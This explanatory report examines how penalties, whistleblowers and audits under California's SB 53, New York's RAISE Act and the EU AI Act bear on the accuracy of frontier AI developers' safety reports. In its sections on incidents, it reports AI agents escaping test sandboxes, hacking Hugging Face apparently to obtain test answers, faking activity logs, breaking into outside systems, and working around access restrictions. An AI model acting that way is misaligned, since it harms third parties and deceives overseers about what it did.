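# Penalties, false-statement liability and whistleblowers as ways to keep AI developers' reports accurate

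## What do AI developers report, and how can a report be wrong?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. They know far more than anyone else about how they built a model, how it behaved in testing and what has gone wrong with it since. Governments increasingly require them to share some of this information. The European Union's reporting duties began in August 2025. California's began on 1 January 2026, as the National Law Review notes, and New York has a similar law.

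Most of what AI developers report is self-reported figures, meaning numbers or factual claims a company supplies about itself that nobody outside has checked. Penalties for false reports, employees who expose them, and audits might each help keep these figures accurate. Whether penalties and employees can keep the figures accurate without audits depends on what developers report and how those reports come to be wrong.

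### What developers report, and to whom

The most exact item developers report is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Lawmakers use it to decide which models to cover. The threshold is 10²⁶ operations in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, and 10²⁵ for the EU's strictest tier of duties. Developers that follow the EU's voluntary code of practice record the figure on a *Model Documentation Form* to two significant figures (for example, 2.4×10²⁵). On the same form, they record the size of the model and of its training data and the energy used, and describe in a few hundred words how the training worked. Developers give this information to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for such models, only on request, and confidentiality rules then protect the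 information.

Developers now publish fewer of these numbers than they used to. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose model size, dataset size or training duration for several of their largest systems, though outsiders can still estimate the compute. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) scored developers' openness out of 100, and the average fell from 58 to 40 in a year. Training data and training compute were among the topics companies disclosed least about.

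Test results are mostly numbers too, and mostly public. Developers publish them in a system card, a long document released with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 runs to more than 300 pages and covers dozens of tests, from coding to resistance to hijacking by malicious text. Readers need to know how a developer got a score to judge what it means, but Wan found that companies disclose results with little about their methods, and seldom enough for anyone to reproduce the results.

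Assessments of catastrophic risk are narrative judgements informed by scores. California sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. In the same system card, Anthropic treated its model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons and judged that it fell short of the threshold for novel ones, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Developers publish a summary of such assessments with each new model. Large developers in California also send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a confidential summary, normally every three months, of the risks from their own internal use of their models. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to the portal for these summaries, which are exempt from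 the state's public-records law.

Developers also report whether they followed their own safety frameworks. A framework is a public document that sets out how a company will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release, and what it will do if so. Twelve developers have published one. "We followed our framework" is a factual claim, but it rarely includes a number.

Incident reports combine a count of incidents with an account of what happened. The ones California requires go confidentially to the same emergency office, which will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027. Companies sometimes publish more than the law requires. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the company's models submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around access restrictions, with minimal harm, but withholds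 the names of the organisations affected. California's definition of a reportable incident is aimed at more serious events, such as a loss of control that injures someone, so the state's rules probably would not have required Anthropic to report these cases.

### Five ways a report can mislead

The simplest way a report can be wrong is through an honest mistake. For example, an engineer might read 4.2×10²⁵ in the training log and type 2.4×10²⁵ into the form. In a real case, Anthropic corrected the Fable and Mythos system card two days after releasing it, because charts in three sections had the wrong model's name and the text gave the wrong setting for the model's best result on one test.

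Some error in estimating training compute is unavoidable, and the European Commission (2025) accepts estimates that developers judge, as best they can, to be within 30% of the true figure. Near a threshold, an error of that size can matter. A developer that estimates 9×10²⁴ FLOP could have used 1.17×10²⁵, which is over the European threshold, even though the Commission's guidelines would allow its estimate.

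A careful and sincere report can still be wrong because the people who wrote it do not know what happened elsewhere in the company. Suppose a developer's quarterly summary states that no model used internally can change training code without human approval, but one team switched off the approval step in March and told nobody.

Anthropic's own publications document cases of this kind of ignorance unusually well. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, the company reported three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. By September it had found a fourth. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search had missed a batch of transcripts, which staff came across only while collecting material for METR, an outside evaluator. The company then searched roughly 481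 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that all four incidents took place in test environments that a contractor, Irregular, had built. Some of the relevant facts therefore lay outside Anthropic.

The other case concerns chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Anthropic tries not to train on this text because doing so might teach models to hide their real reasoning. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that a fraction of training runs had accidentally trained on it because of misconfigured software. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* puts the share at around 8% of training episodes for one model, and notes that the same fault had gone unnoticed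 through the training of two earlier models. Anyone at the company who wrote during those months that it kept the reasoning out of training would have been making an honest mistake.

Redwood Research, an AI safety group, thinks that inspecting 100 random samples would probably have been enough to find this fault. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance of drawing 100 clean ones is about 1 in 4,000. But an earlier, separate fault affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, and the same check would miss a fault that rare at least 99% of the time.

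A figure can also be right under one definition and wrong under another, so a developer can choose the definition that suits it. Suppose a developer spends 6×10²⁴ FLOP on the training run itself and 5×10²⁴ FLOP generating practice answers for the model to learn from, and keeps only the best tenth of those answers. Its total is 1.1×10²⁵ FLOP if it counts all the answers, but 6.5×10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the European threshold, if it counts only the ones it kept.

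Under the European Commission's guidelines, developers must count the compute used to generate discarded answers if the generated data is not public. They can leave out failed experiments and the compute used to train a large "parent" model whose outputs then train a smaller one. The total reported for the smaller model can therefore be correct but low, even if training its parent took far more compute. SB 53 counts the original training run and later modifications but does not mention discarded data, so a developer could honestly report two different totals for the same model. Narrative claims are even less precise, since "Outside experts tested the model" could describe two months of work or an afternoon.

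A report can mislead by omission even if every sentence in it is true. For example, a developer could run five tests of whether its model helps novices make a pathogen, get one alarming result, and publish only the other four. The best measurements of omission come from revisions to safety frameworks. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through successive versions of these frameworks and found that someone reading only the developer's own account of a revision would not learn of 64% of the substantive changes. The share drops to 30% if a vague mention of the general area counts as disclosure. Developers failed to identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one.

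Zhu considers two explanations for the imbalance. The people who write a change log may not know about every change, but that should hide strengthenings and weakenings about equally. The imbalance fits better with organisations keeping up a favourable appearance separate from what they do. I would treat this as tentative because an AI model did the first round of coding, no human other than Zhu coded independently, and only a handful of companies have revised their frameworks.

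*Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) examines a form on which vendors describe their AI products to local governments. It warns that voluntary industry disclosures tend to be selective and risk-averse, and suggests that mandatory disclosures may have the same problem if they rely on open-ended questions.

Finally, a developer can knowingly publish a false report. For example, executives might learn a week before launch that a new model has crossed the company's own danger threshold for cyberattacks, and publish a statement that it has not. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, accept that a developer could understate its risks in this way if no outsider can check. But they think the incentive to mislead is weak, because published documents form a written record that regulators can later hold against the company.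 That record can only hurt the company if someone can compare it with what happened, and very few people can read the claims in a confidential summary.

### Which of these the law reaches

A compute figure that is 20% too low could come from a typing mistake, a forgotten training run, a favorable definition of compute or a lie, and an outsider may not be able to tell which. The cause matters a great deal legally because of the state of mind requirement, which is what a prosecutor or regulator must show about the speaker. Some laws require proof that the speaker knew the statement was false, and sometimes also that the speaker meant to deceive. Others require only negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. A few require only that the statement was inaccurate.

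| | Law requires knowledge | Law requires negligence | Law requires neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Out of reach | Within reach if careless | Within reach |
| Ignorance inside the firm | Usually out of reach | Within reach if the firm should have known | Within reach |
| Convenient definition | Within reach if the firm knew its reading was wrong | Within reach if the reading was unreasonable | Within reach if the legal definition is clear |
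| Omission | Within reach if the firm knew the gap would mislead | Within reach if a careful firm would have filled it | Within reach if the law required the item |
| Knowing falsehood | Within reach, if provable | Within reach | Within reach |

The row for omission also applies only if the law forbids misleading statements as well as false ones, or specifies what a report must contain. Actual statutes combine these elements. California's, for example, exempts reasonable statements that a developer makes in good faith.

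A law that punishes only knowingly false statements gives a company some reason not to look too closely at itself. Charnock and colleagues raise a related worry that publication could discourage developers from examining their internal practices, in case they have to disclose what they find. A stricter law avoids this problem but penalises people for mistakes they made despite taking care.

Most of these laws also cover only false statements that are material, meaning capable of influencing the decision of the person or agency that receives them. The size of an error is a poor guide to whether it is material. Reporting 2.4×10²⁵ FLOP when the truth is 2.5×10²⁵ is a 4% error that probably changes nothing, whereas reporting 9.9×10²⁴ when the truth is 1.01×10²⁵ is a 2% error that wrongly puts the model below the European threshold. Narrative claims are harder to test. It is easy enough to tell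 whether "the risk is low" is material, but someone first has to show that it is false, and two competent experts with the same test results might disagree about that.

### Penalties, whistleblowers and audits

How much penalties imposed after the fact deter lying depends on their size and on the detection probability, the chance that someone discovers a false report and proves it false. Penalties can also make a company more careful if the law also punishes carelessness, but a fine alone does not identify which figure is wrong.

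Whistleblowers, insiders who tell an authority, the public or a superior about suspected wrongdoing in their organisation, can make detection more likely. They are best placed to expose a knowing falsehood, because at least one person must know that the statement is false. A false statement made in ignorance is harder for them to expose. The engineer who switched off the approval step may never see the quarterly summary, particularly if it is confidential, and the person who wrote the summary may never learn what the engineer did. Each would then have only half of the evidence and no reason to complain.

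In an audit, someone outside the firm checks a report directly, by comparing it with the underlying records or running fresh tests. This can reveal an error that nobody inside the firm suspects. Audits vary in strength, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, distinguish four levels of assurance. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, and only at the highest can the auditor rule out significant deception. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible.

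California's legislators have considered all of these tools. SB 1047 would have required annual audits by independent assessors, but the governor vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, passed with civil penalties and whistleblower protections but without the audits, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

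## What can California and New York do about a false safety report?

California's attorney general can sue a large AI developer for up to $1 million over a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. New York's attorney general will be able to do the same from January 2027, and to seek up to $3 million for a repeat violation. Much of what developers report falls outside these powers. By early December 2026, no penalty under California's law had become public, but two disputes in the law's first year give some idea of how it works in practice.

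### Which statements California's ban covers

SB 53 gives every frontier developer a few reporting duties and large ones many more. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model above the 10²⁶ threshold, and it counts as large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new model, giving basics such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and how much outside evaluators took part. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and send Cal OES the confidential summaries on internal use. Any frontier developer that discovers a critical safety incident has 15 days to report it to Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury,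 the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

The ban on false statements, in section 22757.12(e), is separate from these duties. No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such a statement about whether they have implemented and complied with their framework. The word "misleading" covers omissions, so a developer that ran five pathogen tests and published only the four reassuring ones could break the law without writing a false sentence. The ban is also not limited to required documents, so on a plain reading, a statement in an executive's interview could violate it as easily as one in a system card.

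The ban covers a much narrower range of subjects, so a false coding score falls outside it unless the score bears on catastrophic risk. SB 53 does not require developers to report training compute. Each developer calculates its own figure, which only determines whether the law applies. A company that used 1.2×10²⁶ operations but counted 9×10²⁵ would file nothing, so Cal OES would have no figure to question.

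Legislators seem to have noticed this problem. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and must consider whether outsiders could verify which companies and models the law covers.

The exception covers a false statement only if it was both reasonable and made in good faith. An executive who sincerely believed that no internal model could change training code, but never asked anyone, would have acted in good faith but perhaps not reasonably. The ban therefore works much like a negligence rule, and the attorney general does not have to prove that anyone lied. A developer that chose a convenient definition could still use the exception if the choice was reasonable.

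SB 53 does not specify which side has to prove good faith and reasonableness. Who has that burden could decide a close case, because the company holds most of the evidence about what it knew.

### Who can be fined, and how much

The penalty section, 22757.15, covers fewer companies than the ban on false statements, because only a large frontier developer can owe a penalty. A developer with a model above the compute threshold and $100 million in revenue would break the law by lying about catastrophic risk, but it would owe no penalty under SB 53. Other laws might still apply, since SB 53 leaves them in force. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so a user or rival company that spots a false statement can only complain.

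A developer can be penalized for failing to publish or send a compliant document, making a banned statement, failing to report an incident, or failing to follow its own framework. The good-faith exception applies only to banned statements. A developer that sincerely misread its framework could therefore owe a penalty for breaking it, even if its claim to have complied was excusable. On paper at least, the attorney general has an easier case against a developer for breaking its framework than for making a false statement about it.

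A false detail that the ban does not cover, such as a wrong release date, might also make a document non-compliant. However, the law does not specify whether a complete but inaccurate document complies.

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million "per violation", but the law does not define a violation. If a large developer sent Cal OES four quarterly summaries, each repeating the same false sentence about human approval of changes to training code, a court could treat this as one continuing falsehood, with a maximum penalty of $1 million, or as four false statements, with a maximum of $4 million. Switching off the approval step would be a further violation if it broke the company's framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, wrote that fines could run into millions depending on the severity and duration of a violation. The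 statute mentions severity but not duration, so it is unclear whether a falsehood that stands for a year carries a larger fine than one the company corrects in a week.

SB 53 preserves a little evidence. Developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must keep the unredacted information for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what they removed and why. An investigator could check whether the redacted passages contradict the published ones.

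This duty covers only the redacted parts of published documents, not the training logs, test transcripts and internal messages that would show whether the unredacted version was true. SB 53 itself also doesn't give any official a right to demand the unredacted version, so the attorney general would have to use investigative powers from other laws to get it.

### What legislators took out

Earlier versions of California's law would have been tougher on false reports. Governor Gavin Newsom ended the first plan for annual audits when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes his veto message, in which he objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security".

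In July 2025, SB 53 still required annual third-party audits of whether developers complied with their own safety protocols, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* analysis. The audits would have started in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final law dropped this requirement and relies on developers' own statements that they followed their frameworks.

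Amendments of 5 September 2025 removed the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. They also added the good-faith exception, limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and made assessments of internal use confidential. The committee's September analysis (2025) describes these changes as a response to opponents' concerns.

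The loss of the audits and the move to confidentiality probably matter more for accuracy than the smaller fine, because they make false statements less likely to be found. A fine ten times larger would do little to make a summary more accurate when only a few state employees read it.

California has since partly returned to independent assessment. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems from 1 January 2027. The framework is voluntary, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, CIO Dive reports. These laws might produce better auditors, but a developer that expects a bad result can decline to hire one.

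### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came roughly five weeks after it took effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety commitments, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

The model was the first that OpenAI had classified as "High" risk in cybersecurity. According to the Midas Project, the framework required special safeguards to stop such a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place before release.

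OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards are necessary only when a model combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the model's safety report. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts.

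The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work, and that the company should have resolved any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, did not find the wording ambiguous.

OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.3-Codex may have violated SB 53 in two ways. First, OpenAI allegedly breached its framework, and the law's text provides no good-faith defence for that. Second, what it told the public may have been misleading. The introduction to the *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card describes the launch as "activating the associated safeguards". If the framework's safeguards for High-risk models included the ones OpenAI left out, someone who read only the introduction could be misled. But OpenAI explained its narrower reading elsewhere in the same document, which would help it argue that it acted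 openly and reasonably.

No outcome has become public. Nolan reported that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The Midas Project's later post, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, still treats the case as a company evading its own rules.

In this case, outsiders found the possible violation within days, without a whistleblower or an audit, by comparing two documents. They could do this only because both documents were public, and the argument that followed was mostly about what the framework meant. Developers write these frameworks themselves, and the vaguer a framework is, the harder it is to prove that a claim of compliance is false. Developers can also change their frameworks, as long as they publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Fortune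 that the law basically requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice and be honest about it.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The second test concerned an incident that California's reporting rules did not cover. In July 2026, OpenAI was internally testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. The models escaped the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. A letter to OpenAI from the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states cites Hugging Face's count of more than 17,000 actions by the attacking system. METR and Redwood Research later found that about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents had taken part, and that agents had faked parts of their activity logs.

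KQED reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. OpenAI then disclosed its role voluntarily. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

Most of the law's definition of a critical safety incident covers only events that cause harm. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the same is true of theft of or tampering with a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if it is on the scale of mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage.

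The remaining category is a closer fit. It covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. It excludes evaluations designed to elicit this behaviour, and KQED reads that exclusion as covering OpenAI's test. That reading seems open to doubt, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, and faking activity logs is a different behaviour. State officials could still have decided that the deception did not increase catastrophic risk enough. In the remarks Mission Local quotes, they did not say which part of the definition was not met.

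OpenAI did not owe the state an incident report, so it could not be penalised for omitting one. Its public statements about the risk and its claims about its framework still had to be accurate. Calvin and Johnston soon challenged those claims in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026), arguing that the models appeared to meet the framework's highest threshold for cybersecurity, "Critical". Calvin pointed out that the framework requires certain safeguards to be in place before development of such a model can continue.

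What OpenAI knew, and when, would largely determine whether any of its statements was false and whether it made that statement in good faith. The outside investigators did not look into this. Their inquiry covered only 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. They also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well its safeguards worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem.

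An inquiry that needs the company's permission can produce useful facts about the models but leave out the facts a prosecutor would need. Mission Local reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced a separate investigation into the hack.

Reuters later connected OpenAI's agents to a May attack on a German website, which OpenAI had not disclosed. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover that attack either. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, complained at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

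OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose confidential information. These changes would close much of the gap that the Hugging Face case exposed, but they concern monitoring and security, and would not raise the penalty for a false statement.

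The request came in the last days of the legislative session, and there is no sign that it passed. The Department of Technology's annual review may not help, because it covers the definitions of frontier models and developers but not the definition of an incident.

### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act's ban on false statements matches California's nearly word for word, including the exception for statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. It also has the same gap, because the ban covers every frontier developer but the penalties apply only to large ones.

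| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Maximum for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum for later violations | $1 million each | $3 million each |
| Who can sue for these penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
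| Normal deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after deciding, or having good reason to believe, that an incident occurred |

New York also reduced the RAISE Act's penalties. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the original maximums were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

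The way violations are counted matters more in New York because repeat violations carry a higher maximum penalty. If each is a separate violation, four false quarterly summaries could cost a developer up to $10 million in New York and up to $4 million in California. But the text of the amendment, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, does not specify whether "subsequent" means any later violation or only one that follows a court's finding on the first. A developer that publishes a false statement online could face penalties in both states because each law applies in addition to other laws.

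New York's more important difference is probably its new office, which can write rules and consider requiring additional reports or publications, including information after a critical safety incident. Large developers pay its running costs. California's law gives Cal OES no comparable general power, so changing what developers there have to report would generally take a new statute.

The New York office will also be able to penalize large developers $1,000 for each day they fail to correct false information in the disclosure statement they must file every two years. The required contents are mainly the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so this penalty does not help keep safety reports accurate.

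New York defines a critical safety incident the same way California does, and its 72-hour deadline applies only to incidents that meet that definition. Another break-in like the one at Hugging Face might therefore go unreported in New York too, unless the office uses its rulemaking power to ask for more.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress could remove both states' powers. SB 53's own terms exclude cases where federal law overrides it, and members of Congress have proposed several ways to remove these powers. In November 2025, California Attorney General Bonta joined a bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general in opposing one such provision in the annual defence bill (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025).

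A House draft from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, followed in June 2026. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the draft would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". That wording would probably cover both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

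In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a stricter proposal. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. If one does, its effect on false safety reports will depend on whether Congress includes its own ban on them and gives someone the power to enforce it. A federal disclosure duty with no penalty for inaccuracy would be weaker than the state laws it replaced, even if it required developers to disclose more.

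In both states, developers will be able to meet the state incident-reporting rules by following federal rules that the state regulator has designated as equivalent or stricter, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). This option does not cover the states' bans on false statements, which would still apply.

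## What can the European Union do about incorrect answers from a model provider?

The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher, for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information about a general-purpose AI model. Negligence is enough for a fine, so the Commission does not have to prove that the company lied. The Commission gained this power on 2 August 2026 and has since sent questions to more than 30 companies. By early December, no fine or formal proceeding had become public.

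The European Union's power to act on incorrect answers comes from the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence. The Act calls a company that puts a model on the European market a provider. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs a guide to the law, notes that the company can have its headquarters anywhere. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

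### From paperwork to a fine

Providers must keep technical documentation on each model, including how they developed it, and give it to the AI Office on request, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. An annex to the Act lists training compute among the documentation's contents, so a provider whose total falls just below the EU's threshold for stricter duties must still record it. Under California's law, by contrast, no official receives a compute figure.

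Providers of free and open-source models need only a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, unless the model poses systemic risk, the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. A developer that undercounted an open model's compute could therefore avoid both the stricter duties for systemic-risk models and the duty to document that compute.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for the systemic-risk tier, or of learning that it will cross it. Since companies plan large training runs in advance, the two weeks can begin before training ends. The Future of Life Institute thinks it "highly plausible" that the Commission could fine a provider for failing to notify it.

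Outsiders can also prompt the AI Office to act. Its scientific panel has 60 independent experts, including specialists in measuring compute, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page. The panel can send the office a formal alert if a majority of its members suspect that a model belongs in the stricter tier. The office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. Companies that build products on a model can complain about its provider, and the AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers.

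The European Commission's main tool for getting facts from a provider is the request for information. Under the Commission's *Article 91* text, it can ask for the documentation or anything else it needs to assess compliance. A request must include its purpose, a deadline and a warning about fines for false answers. A provider's lawyers can reply for it, but the provider remains fully responsible if the reply is wrong.

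If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can itself evaluate the model under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do it. The procedural rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) let it demand as much access as the provider's own employees have, including access to the model's weights and source code. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would show what the evaluators did.

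An evaluation like this could expose a false claim about what a model can do. For example, the experts could rerun a pathogen test and get a much worse result than the provider reported. Claims about how the company built the model are harder to check. Anyone with the weights can count the model's parameters, but training compute also depends on how much data the model processed, and the weights don't record that. The Commission can request the training logs under Article 91, but it has to trust the provider to hand over the right ones.

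The Commission has no power under Articles 91 to 93 to search a model provider's offices. It does have inspection powers over AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, such as a developer's own chatbot. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) traces these powers to amendments adopted in July 2026.

As a last step, the Commission can fine the provider under Article 101. It can also order a provider to fix a problem or withdraw a model from the market, and it can fine a provider that ignores such an order.

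### Which wrong answers count

The European Commission's *Article 101* text covers a wider range of errors than California's ban on false statements. It covers a false figure for training compute or energy use even if the figure is unrelated to catastrophic risk. The error does not have to be material, although the Commission must consider the error's gravity when setting the fine. The article also covers incomplete information, so omissions count.

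The Commission can fine a provider only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. A typing error in a compute figure could lead to a fine if nobody checked the form. An estimate within the 30% margin that the Commission's guidelines accept would be hard to call negligent. If a company unknowingly made a false claim, such as that no internal model can change training code without approval, a fine would depend on whether the company should have known the claim was false.

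Unlike California's law, Article 101 is most naturally read as covering false information only in replies to requests, because it mentions false information in the same clause as failure to comply with a request. A false score in a public system card, or a false statement in a document the company volunteered, would probably not be enough for a fine under that clause. The Commission would have to show that the company had broken some other duty, such as the duty to keep proper documentation. The Commission can get around this by making a formal request, because the company then has to repeat its claim under threat of a fine.

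A different provision, Article 99(5), covers false information given to national authorities and to the bodies that certify high-risk AI systems. Agent Liability EU, a compliance guide, puts the maximum fine at 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, whichever is higher. A large company could therefore face a maximum fine three times as high for making the same false statement to the Commission.

Article 101, as currently in force, caps fines for failing to comply with the AI Office's information requests at 3%, but published accounts sometimes mix up the caps. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives 1%. A Reuters story in Dunya News, *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems*, gives 7%, which is the cap for using AI in ways the Act bans outright.

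### What a "simple request" obliges a provider to do

The AI Office titled its first requests "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers in the EU. The phrase has a settled meaning in EU competition law. A company can choose not to answer a simple request, but if it does answer, the Commission can fine it up to 1% of its turnover for incorrect or misleading information, as Wolters Kluwer's *European Commission imposes first ever fine for incomplete reply to information request* explains. The Commission has to adopt a formal decision to compel an answer.

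Article 91 makes no such distinction. It obliges the provider to supply what the Commission requests, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to do so. On paper, then, a provider that ignores even a simple request already risks a fine.

In practice the Commission may be more lenient. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission can send a second request to a company that doesn't reply, and that the company risks a fine only if it ignores that one too. While negotiating the 2026 amendments, EU governments backed a similar approach for some of the AI Office's requests. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act* describes a draft that imposes no duty to answer a simple request but sets fines for distorted data.

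On either reading, a company risks a penalty for a false reply, including one to the first letter. If it can ignore that letter without penalty, a company with something to hide has a reason to wait for the second letter instead of lying. Waiting would slow the Commission down, but allowing it is probably better for accuracy than a rule that pushed companies into hasty answers.

### The first requests

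The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, but accounts of them differ slightly. Euractiv describes two sets, one on safety and security for some developers of the most advanced models, and one on copyright for more than 30 companies. Reuters reports that more than 30 companies received the safety questions, with copyright and transparency questions following later. Mätzler's account fits Euractiv's better because it describes additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk.

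The Commission has not named the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, confirmed to Reuters that they included Chinese companies. She was still assessing the replies on 9 October.

According to Euractiv, the safety questions concerned how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission also asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Most of these questions ask for descriptions, which are harder to prove false than numbers. For example, "We give evaluators extensive access" could be misleading without containing a checkable error. The containment question is an exception because a later escape would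 be strong evidence against a confident yes.

In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. The incidents were the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report. These may be the August requests rather than new ones, since the topics Virkkunen listed in a speech that day were much the same.

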